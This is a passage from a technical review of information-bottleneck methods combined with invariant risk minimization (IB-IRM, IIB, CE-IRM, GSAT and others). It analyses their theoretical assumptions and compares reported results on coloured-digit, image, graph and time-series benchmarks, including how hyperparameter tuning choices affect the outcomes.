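Other work questions whether one can measure compression in ordinary networks at all. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that when every layer is a deterministic function of the input and the activation function is strictly increasing, such as tanh or the sigmoid, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which scales down negative values instead of setting them to zero, and calls the quantity vacuous for almost all settings of the network's parameters.

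For example, AC-CMNIST has 50,000 training images. If no two have exactly the same representation, the representation contains log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits of information about the input, whatever the network has learned. Earlier studies reported values that changed during training because they sorted each unit's output into bins before measuring. Binning also made the quantity finite, but the result was not the mutual information of the actual network.

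This objection does not affect the variance penalty as a piece of computation. The variance is finite, depends on the weights and is easy to estimate. What suffers is the claim that lowering it compresses the input, because in a one-to-one network it removes no bits at all. (The coloured-digit networks use plain ReLU, which turns all negative values into 0 and so can lose information.) With Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to the representation, the claim is sound again for a single unit, since the Gaussian bound gives

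I(X; T + ε) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + Var(T)/σ²)

With the zero-entropy noise of Kirsch and coauthors, a variance of 1 allows at most 2.1 bits and a variance of 0.25 at most 1.2 bits. As σ² goes to zero, the upper bound goes to infinity for any fixed variance.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk raise different objections, which apply when the label is a function of the input, as in FIIF problems without label noise. Besides the failure of β to select intermediate levels of compression, they show that every point on the optimal trade-off curve has an uninteresting solution, such as the earlier example of showing the penny's result with some probability and otherwise a blank. They also show that the layers of an accurate classifier cannot strictly trade prediction for compression, which matters for theories of how deep networks learn but has little bearing on a training penalty.

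The failure of β does not carry over directly to γ, because the best score in the two-feature example changes smoothly with γ. But every positive γ selects the same feature, so sweeping γ also does not produce representations that keep different amounts of the input. The blank-or-penny solutions need a random mapping, so a deterministic feature extractor cannot produce them.

Kirsch and coauthors say it is still unclear whether bottleneck objectives help because of the bottleneck principle or through an unrelated mechanism. For example, the variance penalty might help only because it keeps scores from growing along with the background's early lead, as in Theorem 5.

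### Weaknesses inherited from IRMv1

Ahuja and colleagues concede that criticisms of IRMv1 also apply to their loss because it contains the same penalty. They mention IRMv1's failure in non-linear models and the difficulty of tuning λ, and suggest combining the bottleneck with other approximations of invariance.

The variance term can make tuning harder because it conflicts with the IRMv1 penalty. Penalising the variance of the output makes the scores smaller than minimising the risk alone would. IRMv1 penalises scores that could be rescaled to lower the risk, and scaling up these smaller scores would nearly always do so. Only a constant output of zero satisfies both penalties.

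In the two-feature example with λ = 100 and γ = 0.1, among rules that ignore the background, an almost constant output has a total loss of about 0.69 per environment, while the best rule with a sizeable score has about 2.1. With γ = 0, the total loss would go to zero as the scores grow, so the combination of the two penalties favours collapse. Moving the variance penalty to the penultimate layer removes this conflict, because the last layer can restore the scale of the outputs. This may partly explain why the penultimate layer worked better on the coloured digits, but the same freedom lets the network avoid the penalty.

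## What other ways are there to limit information alongside invariance?

A network can often reduce a variance penalty by scaling down its representation, without discarding any information. Other methods add noise to the representation so that rescaling no longer helps, limit the representation's spread within each class, or randomly drop parts of the input. They also differ in what they hold invariant.

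### Invariance as conditional information

Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, developed their method, IIB, at about the same time as Ahuja and colleagues developed IB-IRM. Their preprint dates from June 2021. They treat the environment as a random variable E and ask how much it adds about the label once the representation Z = Φ(X) is known:

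I(Y;E|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|E,Z)

This is zero when each value of Z gives the same label probabilities in every training environment. IIB chooses the feature extractor that maximises

I(Y;Z) − λ · I(Y;E|Z) − β · I(X;Z)

The first and last terms form the information bottleneck, and the middle one replaces the IRM constraint.

Suppose we pool the two training environments of AC-CMNIST in equal parts. The digit's shape has 0.19 bits of information about the label, and its invariance term is zero. Colour has 0.39 bits and an invariance term of only 0.014, because its error rates in the two environments, 10% and 20%, are close. Shape and colour together have 0.49 bits and a term of 0.012. If β is negligible, λ must therefore exceed about 24 for shape alone to score best.

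The paper's only formal result is that if I(Y;E|Z) = 0, the average label given Z does not depend on the environment. This follows directly from the definition and covers only the environments in the training data. Li, Shen and colleagues prove nothing about the compression term and leave the theory of the bottleneck for nonlinear predictors to future work.

Their causal graph is also a PIIF graph. The label and the environment both influence the spurious feature, so the label still depends on the environment when all features are known. In an FIIF problem it does not, so the invariance constraint, like IRM's, allows keeping every feature, and only the compression term can remove the spurious ones.

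### Noise and two predictors

None of the three information terms is easy to compute for a neural network, so IIB replaces them with losses. Its encoder is random: for each input it computes the mean and covariance of a Gaussian and draws Z from it. The three losses are

- Lᵢ, the cross-entropy of an environment-agnostic predictor fᵢ, which receives only Z;
- L_d, the cross-entropy of an environment-aware predictor f_d, which receives Z and the environment;
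- L_z, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the Gaussian for each input and a fixed reference distribution r(z).

Training solves

min over encoder and fᵢ, max over f_d of Lᵢ + β · L_z + λ · (Lᵢ − L_d)

L_d is subtracted, so maximising over f_d makes the environment-aware predictor as accurate as possible. When both predictors are optimal for the current Z, Lᵢ − L_d equals I(Y;E|Z). If f_d is poorly trained, L_d is too high and the penalty is too small. Unlike IRMv1, this penalty does not assume a linear classifier.

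L_z is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and it prevents the rescaling that defeats the variance penalty. Let r be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the usual choice. For one unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the divergence is 0.5. Dividing both by 10 raises it to 1.81, even though the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged and Z is just as informative. Shrinking only the mean avoids this increase, but it makes Z less informative because the signal is smaller relative to the noise.

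Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, use the same three information terms for a device that sends image features to a server. To avoid an extra predictor for each environment, they approximate I(Y;E|Z) by how much a small adjustment of the shared classifier could lower the loss in each environment. To first order, this reduction depends on the gradient of the loss, and their method, VIFE, penalises the squared gradient, as IRMv1 does. For a step of fixed length, the reduction is proportional to the gradient's length, not its square, but both are zero together. IRMv1's penalty is thus roughly a local version of IIB's.

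In VIFE, the communication channel adds the noise, and a limit on transmission power stops the device from making its signal so strong that the noise has little effect. Li, Shao and colleagues point out that colour has lower entropy than digit shape, so compression alone could favour colour. They report that VIFE outperforms their baselines in simulations on coloured digits and coloured objects.

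### What is the compression supposed to remove?

Li, Shen and colleagues identify two kinds of feature that can survive an invariance penalty. One kind, pseudo-invariant features, consists of combinations of spurious features that look stable in training. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and coauthors, each additional environment rules out roughly one spurious feature, so if there are fewer environments than spurious features, some combination of them still satisfies the penalty.

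Nagarajan and coauthors describe geometric skews, which come from an imbalance in the training set. If most cows in the training images stand on grass and a few stand on sand, a classifier can use the grass for the majority and needs only enough weight on the animal to correct the exceptions. Separating many examples by the animal alone takes larger weights than separating a few, so a preference for small weights favours using both the grass and the animal.

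To motivate compression, Li, Shen and colleagues consider four features: one invariant, one pseudo-invariant, one that causes a geometric skew and one openly spurious. If a linear classifier may use only one of them, the invariance constraint rules out the openly spurious feature, and the invariant feature has the lowest risk of the rest. They then replace the limit on the number of features with a limit on information, because

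I(X;[Z₁,Z₂]) ≥ I(X;Z₁)

This inequality shows that adding a feature never reduces the information retained. It does not show that the invariant feature takes fewer bits than a spurious one, or that compression removes a pseudo-invariant feature that lowers the training error. Such a feature stays unless β times the bits it adds exceeds the information it contributes about the label.

In the two-feature example of cows and camels, the spurious bit adds no information about the label once the invariant bit is known. With equal amounts of data at p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, keeping both bits gives a score of 1 − 1.61β, while keeping the invariant bit alone gives 1 − β. Compression therefore favours the invariant bit for every β between 0 and 1, and no representation Z can score higher, because Z cannot contain more information about the label than about the input.

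But another representation does equally well. Its encoder computes the score with weights (1, 0.5) and outputs only whether the score is at least 0. This output equals the invariant bit on every training input, so all three information terms are the same, yet it misclassifies the cow on a background with greenness −3. The linear proof for IB-IRM avoids this problem because it limits the entropy of the score before the threshold. But IIB is designed for nonlinear networks, where the encoder can apply the threshold itself.

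### What IIB achieved

On CS-CMNIST, Li, Shen and colleagues report test accuracies of 74.2% for IIB, 71.8% for IB-IRM, 58.0% for IRM and 11.2% for ERM. IIB's lead over IB-IRM is about half of IIB's standard deviation of 4.8 points. The ERM result is close to guessing among ten classes, whereas Ahuja and colleagues reported 60.3% for ERM on this dataset.

The second synthetic test adds coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a particular pattern more common in each class, and removes them at test time. IIB scores 71.0%, IB-ERM 69.7%, IB-IRM 65.8%, ERM 65.6% and IRM 42.7%.

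Li, Shen and colleagues also remove one term at a time. They report 69.52% without the invariance term and 66.93% without the compression term, but they list the same figures and standard deviations for both CS-CMNIST and the photographs. At least one pair is presumably a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence about which term matters.

On DomainBed, a standard collection of benchmarks, IIB averages 64.9% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 64.0% for the best of 13 other methods, 63.2% for ERM and 62.0% for IRM. The comparison does not include IB-IRM. IIB scores highest on PACS, Office-Home (photographs and drawings of everyday objects) and DomainNet (a larger collection of image styles). On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, it scores 45.8%, while the best method scores 48.7%.

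IIB is very sensitive to β. On rotated handwritten digits with λ = 100, its nonlinear version scores 97.3% at β = 0.0001 but 63.2% at β = 0.001, where too much compression discards useful information. ERM scores 97.7% on the same data. At β = 0.0001, raising λ from 1 to 100 changes accuracy by only half a point.

### Entropy within each class

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, keep the IRMv1 penalty but limit the entropy of the representation given the label. Their method, CE-IRM, minimises

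L_IRM + β · H(Z|Y)

where L_IRM is the IRMv1 loss. Since

H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − I(Y;Z)

information about the label is free, and only variation within a class costs anything. In the two-feature example at p = 0.9, the invariant and spurious bits tie on entropy. Given the label, the invariant bit has none left and the spurious bit has 0.47 bits, so conditioning breaks the tie.

In a weighted loss, however, conditioning changes less than it seems to. If the cross-entropy R of the best classifier stands for H(Y|Z), then

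R + β · H(Z|Y) = (1 + β) · [ R + β/(1 + β) · H(Z) ] − β · H(Y)

and the last term is constant. The result is a plain entropy penalty with a weight below 1, however large β is. This ceiling does protect against collapse when the label is clean. In the two-feature example, keeping the invariant bit costs less than the 1 bit of loss from a constant prediction as long as the weight on H(Z) is below 1.

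Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019) had already derived this identity in *Entropy Penalty*. They penalised variance within each class to make image classifiers ignore spurious features, without using environments. The penalty worked on the first hidden layer but not on the last, whereas Ahuja and colleagues had more success with the penultimate layer. Arpit and colleagues assume that the unreliable features are the ones only weakly correlated with the label. This assumption fails on AC-CMNIST, where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

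The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that their principle recovers the invariant features has four assumptions:

1. Given the label, the invariant and spurious features are independent.
2. The invariant feature has less entropy given the label: H(Z_inv|Y) < H(Z_spu|Y).
3. The representation is a sum a · Z_inv + b · Z_spu, and it and both features have a variance of 1 within each class.
4. The invariance method returns such a sum at every limit on the conditional entropy.

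Assumptions 1 and 3 imply a² + b² = 1. A form of the entropy power inequality, which concerns sums of independent variables, then gives

H(Z|Y) ≥ a² · H(Z_inv|Y) + b² · H(Z_spu|Y)

By assumption 2, the right-hand side exceeds H(Z_inv|Y) unless b = 0. Setting the entropy limit to exactly H(Z_inv|Y) therefore leaves only the invariant feature.

The argument depends mostly on Assumption 2. If the spurious feature had less entropy given the label, the same argument would select it instead. For continuous features with equal variance, entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution, and a Gaussian has the most entropy. In that case, the assumption means that the invariant feature is further from Gaussian, which has no obvious connection with being stable across environments.

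The first assumption also differs from the one Ahuja and colleagues use. In their theorem, the spurious features are a noisy linear function of the invariant ones, so the two sets of features usually remain dependent within a class. The two results therefore apply to largely different data.

The assumptions also fit poorly with the training loss. Nguyen and colleagues reuse Ahuja and colleagues' variance-based code for H(Z). But under assumption 3, every candidate representation has the same variance within each class, so candidates can differ in total variance only if their class averages differ. Minimising the total variance would therefore favour representations whose class averages are close together, whether or not those representations use the spurious feature.

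In the CE-IRM paper's experiments, CE-IRM reaches 85.7% on CS-CMNIST, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM, a figure taken from Ahuja and colleagues. The paper attributes the gain to assumption 1, which holds there because colour depends only on the digit's class. But the assumption also holds in AC-CMNIST, where CE-IRM scores 17.5% and ERM 17.2%. The second assumption explains the contrast better. In CS-CMNIST, the label determines the digit's class but leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about colour. In AC-CMNIST, the label leaves more uncertainty about shape (0.81 bits) than about colour (0.61 bits).

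Tuning may also have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues add another cross-entropy term to estimate H(Y|Z). If this term is close to the loss the network already minimises, CE-IRM is roughly IB-IRM with an effective variance weight between about 0.1 and 1. The coarse search for IB-IRM tried no weights in that range above 0.1.

On Example 3 of the linear unit tests with six environments, CE-IRM scores 84% and IRM 86%. On the scrambled version, CE-IRM scores 90% and IRM 86%. The standard deviations are 17 to 19 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. With three environments, both methods score within two points of 50%, which is chance level.

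### Selecting part of a graph

For molecules and other graphs, a method can limit information by choosing a subgraph. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, do this without environment labels and without an invariance term. Their method, GSAT, gives each edge a probability p of staying in the graph, draws a random subgraph and predicts the label from it. The penalty for each edge is

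p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

With GSAT's default r = 0.7, the penalty on an edge is zero when its probability p of being kept is 0.7, 0.36 nats when it is always kept and 1.20 nats when it is always dropped. GSAT therefore penalises certainty about an edge and does not simply prefer small subgraphs. Training raises p towards 1 for edges that improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

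Miao and colleagues also state a guarantee for the case where a subgraph G* determines the label through an invertible function, apart from noise that is independent of the graph. In that case, G* maximises I(G_S;Y) − β · I(G_S;G) over all subgraphs G_S, for any β from 0 to 1. Invertibility is restrictive because it allows only one pattern per noise-free label.

The proof holds only without label noise, because it needs the label to determine G* exactly. If G* is one of two equally common patterns and 25% of labels are flipped, G* shares 0.19 bits of information with the label and 1 bit with the graph, so an empty subgraph scores higher than G* for any β above 0.19.

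GSAT nevertheless did well on Spurious-Motif, an artificial three-class problem in which the part of the graph that doesn't determine the label still correlates with it in training. At the strongest correlation, GSAT scored 53.1%, against 35.1% for IRM, 34.8% for V-REx and 33.6% for ERM. Using a more expressive network helped more than GSAT did. That network scored 61.4% without GSAT and 57.0% with it.

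CIGA, the graph method of Chen and coauthors, does require invariance, but it too works without environment labels. A method without these labels has to make assumptions about how the spurious part varies within the pooled data.

### Limiting information about the environment

Other methods restrict what the representation reveals about the environment. *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2020), an early example that also has a bottleneck, penalises differences between representations of the same class across environments.

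Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, go further and drop the labels. They require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment:

Pᵉ(Φ(X)) = Pᵉ′(Φ(X)) for all e, e′

The linear method PICA handles two environments with centred Gaussian data and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. Among directions u with (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0, it chooses the one with the most variance. This condition is stricter than equal variance, which requires only uᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0. For example, if Σ₁ − Σ₂ is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, the direction (1, 1) has equal variance in both environments, but PICA excludes it.

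Their deep method, VIAE, is an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a narrow representation. One encoder, shared by all environments, produces the invariant part of the representation, and each environment has its own encoder for the rest. Norman and Meir describe the narrow representation as an information bottleneck, citing Ahuja and colleagues, but VIAE keeps information that helps reconstruct the input, which need not be the information that predicts a label. In their demonstrations with coloured digits and digits with a white square in one corner, the generated images keep the same digit when the environment part changes.

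*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) trains an encoder with labels and two penalties. The first is the squared difference between the best linear predictors for each pair of environments. It has a scale problem, because multiplying the representation by 10 divides the best linear weights by 10 and the penalty by 100. The second penalty is lower when another network fails to identify the environment from the representation, so it limits information about the environment, not about the input in general.

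Requiring a representation to have the same distribution in every environment is risky when class frequencies vary. In Example 2 of the linear unit tests, the share of cows differs between environments, so the distribution of any representation that identifies the animal must differ too. Enforcing the requirement strictly therefore excludes the invariant feature, which the condition I(Y;E|Z) = 0 allows.

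Even that condition can cost accuracy. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) splits the label information that a representation loses as follows:

I(Y;X|Z) = I(Y;E|Z) + I(Y;X|E,Z) − I(Y;E|X)

Reducing the first term on the right can increase the second if the encoder discards features that still predict the label within each environment. For cases where such features are valuable, the paper proposes modelling the effect of the environment instead of removing it.

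Some recent work on language models also uses bottlenecks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies one to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) applies one to models that take both images and text. It acknowledges that a bottleneck alone does not guarantee generalization to completely different domains and may need additional information about those domains.

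### The methods side by side

| Method | Limit on information | Invariance condition | How training estimates the terms | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-IRM (2021) | Entropy of the output | Same best classifier in every environment | Variance and IRMv1 gradient | Optimal worst-case error in linear models, with a gap for continuous features |
| IIB (2022) | I(X;Z) | I(Y;E\|Z) = 0 | Divergence from a reference distribution; two competing predictors | Invariance in training environments only; nothing on compression |
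| CE-IRM (2022) | H(Z\|Y) | As in IB-IRM | Variance, an extra cross-entropy and IRMv1 gradient | Recovers the invariant feature if it has less entropy given the label |
| VIFE (2024) | I(X;Z) after channel noise | I(Y;E\|Z) = 0 | Divergence from a reference distribution; squared gradient | Upper bound on the bottleneck terms; no recovery guarantee |
| GSAT (2022) | Information in a random subgraph | None; no environment labels | Penalty on each edge's probability | The label-determining subgraph is optimal, if labels have no noise |
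| VIAE (2025) | Narrow representation | Same feature distribution in every environment | Autoencoder with shared and separate encoders | No guarantee that the bottleneck finds invariant features |
| Clinical method (2026) | Information about the environment | Same best linear predictor in every environment | Environment classifier; differences between predictors | No guarantee stated for the combined loss |

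## How well do the combined methods work in experiments?

Ahuja and colleagues tested ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM on the linear unit tests, the two sets of coloured digits and two collections of photographs. Their theory predicts that the entropy term helps on FIIF problems, that the invariance term helps on PIIF problems, and that IB-IRM does well on both. IB-ERM mostly behaved as predicted. IB-IRM, which they recommend when the class of the problem is unknown, was less reliable.

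### Linear unit tests

Each unit test result is an average over 50 randomly generated datasets. For each method, one of 20 random hyperparameter settings was chosen using held-out data from the training environments. The table gives the mean squared error for Example 1 and the share of misclassified data points for the other two tests. The oracle is a model trained on data with shuffled spurious features.

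| Problem | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (PIIF) | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1 (PIIF) | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 (FIIF) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 (FIIF) | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 (PIIF) | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
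| Example 3 (PIIF) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Example 2, the problem with cows and camels, gives the clearest evidence for the entropy term. In the test data, the background has no link to the animal, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the three environments. A classifier that looks only at the background would therefore have errors of about 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42, which average 0.45. Li and Xie report errors of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.41 for IRM, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about the animal.

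The variance penalty probably helps because the weights on the much smaller animal features don't have to grow as far. Suppose the classes are balanced, the background matches the animal in 97% of cases, and the background weights are always optimal for the current animal weights. With the logistic loss alone, each of the five animal weights must reach about 42 before the classifier gets a cow on sand right. With the penalty at γ = 0.9, the median of the random search, they need to reach only about 2.4. This fits the explanation that ERM fails on this test because training stops too early.

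With six environments, IB-ERM still works but IB-IRM fails, although an invariance method should benefit from more environments. IB-IRM's error is 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which would fit it solving a few of the 50 datasets and doing as badly as IRM on the rest. Ahuja and colleagues say that IB-IRM benefits from the entropy term on Example 2, but this is true only with three environments. They do not explain the failure with six. One possible cause is the conflict between the two penalties over the size of the scores.

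On Example 1, most of the improvement over ERM comes from the invariance term. With three environments, IRM closes about 75% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, IB-IRM 57% and IB-ERM 14%. With six environments, the methods rank in the same order, but the errors vary widely between datasets (the standard deviations are between 39 and 60) because the noise levels in the additional environments are chosen at random and are often much higher.

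No method does better than guessing on Example 3 with three environments. With six, IRM has the lowest error, but its lead of 0.05 over IB-IRM is only slightly larger than a standard error of about 0.04.

Ahuja and colleagues switched each penalty on and off in an ablation with six environments. The results agree with the theory about which penalty matters in each example. The IRMv1 penalty alone helped most on Example 1, the variance penalty alone helped most on Example 2, and both penalties helped on Example 3.

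### Coloured digits and photographs

The image experiments are less uniform. The number of repetitions ranges from 3 to 30, and each dataset has its own tuning procedure. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Runs | Tuned on | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST (FIIF) | 5 | Training environments | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
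| AC-CMNIST (PIIF) | 30 | Test environment | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| Terra Incognita (counted as FIIF) | 3 | Training environments | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds (counted as FIIF) | 4 | No tuning | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

On CS-CMNIST, the entropy term raises accuracy by about 11 points, far more than the variation between runs. The oracle scores 99.0%, so this closes only about 30% of the gap, although Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on FIIF problems. IB-IRM, which adds the invariance term, has practically the same accuracy as IB-ERM.

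The Terra Incognita result comes from one of the dataset's four camera locations. IB-ERM beats ERM by 6.6 points, but with three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points. IRM also beats ERM by nearly 5 points, which the theory does not predict for an FIIF problem, and adding the entropy term to IRM does not improve the result. One location and three runs per method are too little evidence for a conclusion either way.

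COCO matches the theory better. Each object class has its own background colour in 80% of training images, and test backgrounds have colours that never occurred in training. The spurious features therefore lack support overlap, in which case ERM and IRM can fail (Theorem 3) and the entropy limit helps (Theorem 4). IB-ERM gains 9 points over ERM, but IB-IRM gains only 2.4. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would let IB-IRM put more weight on the entropy term. They set both penalty weights to 1, so the suggestion is reasonable but untested in this experiment.

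IB-IRM does not clearly beat the better of IRM and IB-ERM on any of these datasets, and Theorem 4 doesn't guarantee that it will. The practical reason to combine the terms is to avoid having to know the class of the problem in advance, but this only works if IB-IRM performs close to the better of the two methods in every case. It does so on both sets of coloured digits, but not on COCO or on Example 2 with six environments.

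### Which data should choose the hyperparameters?

Researchers must choose the penalty weights in invariance methods. They can train a model at each candidate setting and keep the one that is most accurate on held-out data from the training environments. They can also choose using labelled data from the test environment, but this gives the method information it would not have in a real application. Ahuja and colleagues followed earlier work in using test-environment data for their main AC-CMNIST results, and they call this a limitation of all current approaches on that dataset.

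The choice decides the outcome. These are the AC-CMNIST accuracies when the validation data amount to 5% of the images:

| Method | Tuned on training environments | Tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| IB-ERM | 17.7 | 50.2 |
| IRM | 16.5 | 67.0 |
| IB-IRM | 18.4 | 67.7 |

Larger validation sets change little. With training-environment tuning, every result lies between 16% and 19%. (The appendix table with the test-tuned results has a caption that says CS-CMNIST, but its numbers are the AC-CMNIST ones from the main results.)

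This failure occurs because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any procedure that selects the model with the best training-environment accuracy will favour one that relies on colour, even if a better model is among the candidates. On CS-CMNIST, by contrast, shape can classify every image, while colour is right in about 95.5% of training images, so selecting by training accuracy favours models that use shape. The results there hardly depend on the tuning data, with IB-ERM scoring 71.8% when tuned on training data and 71.7% when tuned on test data.

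IB-ERM's 50% accuracy on AC-CMNIST is chance level, because the task has two nearly equally common classes, though it is well above ERM's 17%. The penalty has probably collapsed the representation so that the model gives the same answer for every image, a possibility Ahuja and colleagues do not discuss. The standard deviation of 0.5 points is also about what random labels would give on 10,000 test images. The grid for γ is so coarse at small weights that the search may have included few models between one that follows colour and one that ignores its input. Selection on test data would favour the latter, because guessing is more accurate than following a rule that is usually wrong.

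IB-IRM's small lead over IRM is also doubtful. IB-IRM is ahead by 0.7 points when 5% of the data is used for validation, but IRM is ahead by 0.05 points when 20% is used. The grid for IB-IRM includes γ = 0.1 at every value of λ, so tuning could result in something close to plain IRM. On AC-CMNIST, the entropy term does no harm if the tuning data come from the test environment, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

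Tuning might not be enough even with the right data. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses the trade-off between the training loss and the IRMv1 penalty. It argues that the relaxation in IRMv1 can leave the desired invariant predictor off the Pareto front, the set of solutions where neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. No choice of λ would then find that predictor by minimising those two losses. The paper proposes adding the V-REx penalty as a further objective. IB-IRM keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds a different kind of objective, which might move the front helpfully but was not designed to fix this problem.

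### Does the theory explain the gain on CS-CMNIST?

The main image result in favour of the entropy term is on CS-CMNIST, but it does not confirm Theorem 4. The theorem gives an improvement over ERM when the spurious features take values at test time that they never took in training, whereas the test images of CS-CMNIST have the same ten colours as the training images.

They also contain few new combinations of digit and colour. The second training environment has 20,000 images, of which 10% have a random colour. That makes about 2,000 images spread over 100 combinations, or roughly 20 for each. A 7 in the colour that belongs to the 3s is rare in training, but it does occur. Joint support overlap therefore roughly holds, and Theorem 3 says that ERM and IRM should both succeed under this condition. (Both theorems concern linear models, so they could at most be a guide to what a convolutional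 network does.)

ERM nevertheless scores 60%. About 10% of test images have their digit's usual colour by chance. If both models classify all of these correctly, ERM is right on about 56% of the other images and IB-ERM on about 69%. Both have learned to use shape to some extent, but still predict from colour in many cases where shape and colour indicate different digits.

Finite data and limited training seem a better explanation. Only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a colour that contradicts the digit, so a network can get its loss quite low before it has learned much from them. Training lasts 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images, which is about six passes through the data if each batch covers both environments, or about thirteen if each covers one. Theorem 5, on learning speed, is closer to this situation than Theorem 4, because a network stopped after a fixed number of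 steps would benefit from faster learning.

One could test this by training ERM for much longer or by adding more images with random colours. If ERM caught up, the penalty would mainly help the model learn faster from few counterexamples. If a gap remained, a preference like the one in Theorem 4 would be more plausible.

IRMv1 trains nearly the same model as ERM on this dataset because its penalty is almost zero for any network that fits clean training labels well, whichever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, then the squared gradient that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change.

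### Later benchmarks

*WOODS* (2022) is a collection of ten time-series datasets for testing generalization to new environments. Its comparison includes IB-ERM but not IB-IRM. Each method got 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the search ran three times. The table gives average accuracy for five real-world classification datasets and three synthetic ones.

| Method | Real data, tuned on training environments | Synthetic data, tuned on training environments | Synthetic data, tuned on test environment |
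|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 10.0 | 23.7 |
| IRM | 62.6 | 10.1 | 54.1 |
| V-REx | 59.6 | 10.0 | 54.7 |
| IB-ERM | 67.6 | 9.8 | 26.8 |

IB-ERM has the highest average of nine methods on the real data. Most of its lead over ERM comes from two datasets, SEDFx (69.5% against 67.3%) and LSA64 (57.3% against 53.4%). The difference is under half a point on two others, and IB-ERM is slightly worse on HHAR. It also slightly outperforms ERM on electricity forecasting and on recognising emotions in speech. The gains are modest, but IRM and V-REx lose several points on the same data, so an entropy term without an invariance term was the better choice there.

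As in AC-CMNIST, the synthetic datasets contain a spurious feature that predicts the label well in training, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time. With tuning on data from the training environments, every method scores about 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With tuning on test data, IRM and V-REx score slightly above chance, but IB-ERM does not. IB-ERM does worse than a constant prediction would, so the search did not even find a collapsed model, though it did on AC-CMNIST.

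Li and Xie tested IB-IRM in their 2025 paper on Feature Matching Intervention (FMI), the method that resamples the data to break the link between the label and a first network's predictions. They used two datasets, the binary coloured digits in DomainBed and WaterBirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For the digits, they used each of the three environments in turn as the test environment and chose hyperparameters by leaving out one training environment at a time. For WaterBirds, they tuned on held-out training data. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the digit columns are named after the colour error in the test environment.

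| Method | Digits, 0.1 | Digits, 0.2 | Digits, 0.9 | Digits, average | WaterBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 37.7 | 54.8 |
| IRM | 47.0 | 53.0 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 48.8 |
| IB-IRM | 49.9 | 51.4 | 10.0 | 37.1 | 48.5 |
| V-REx | 56.8 | 51.9 | 9.9 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| FMI | 27.0 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 44.1 | 64.8 |

IB-IRM is indistinguishable from ERM on the digits. When the test environment has a colour error of 0.9, its accuracy is exactly that of predicting from colour alone. Leaving out a training environment does not help in that case, because colour predicts the label in the same direction in the environments with errors of 0.1 and 0.2. FMI avoids this failure because it resamples, but its accuracy drops to 27% when the test environment has a colour error of 0.1, and even its average accuracy is below chance. Li and Xie attribute the drop to the lack of a strong spurious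 signal in the training data, which violates their assumption.

On WaterBirds, IB-IRM scores about 6 points below ERM, but this result is hard to interpret. According to the text, the test environment consists only of land birds on water, but according to the table's caption, it consists of images with land backgrounds. If the text is right, every test image belongs to the same class. A model could then score 100% by always answering "land bird", and a general shift towards one answer would affect accuracy as much as the features the model uses. This would also explain why one of the other methods scored only 6%.

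### Is IB-IRM more consistent between environments?
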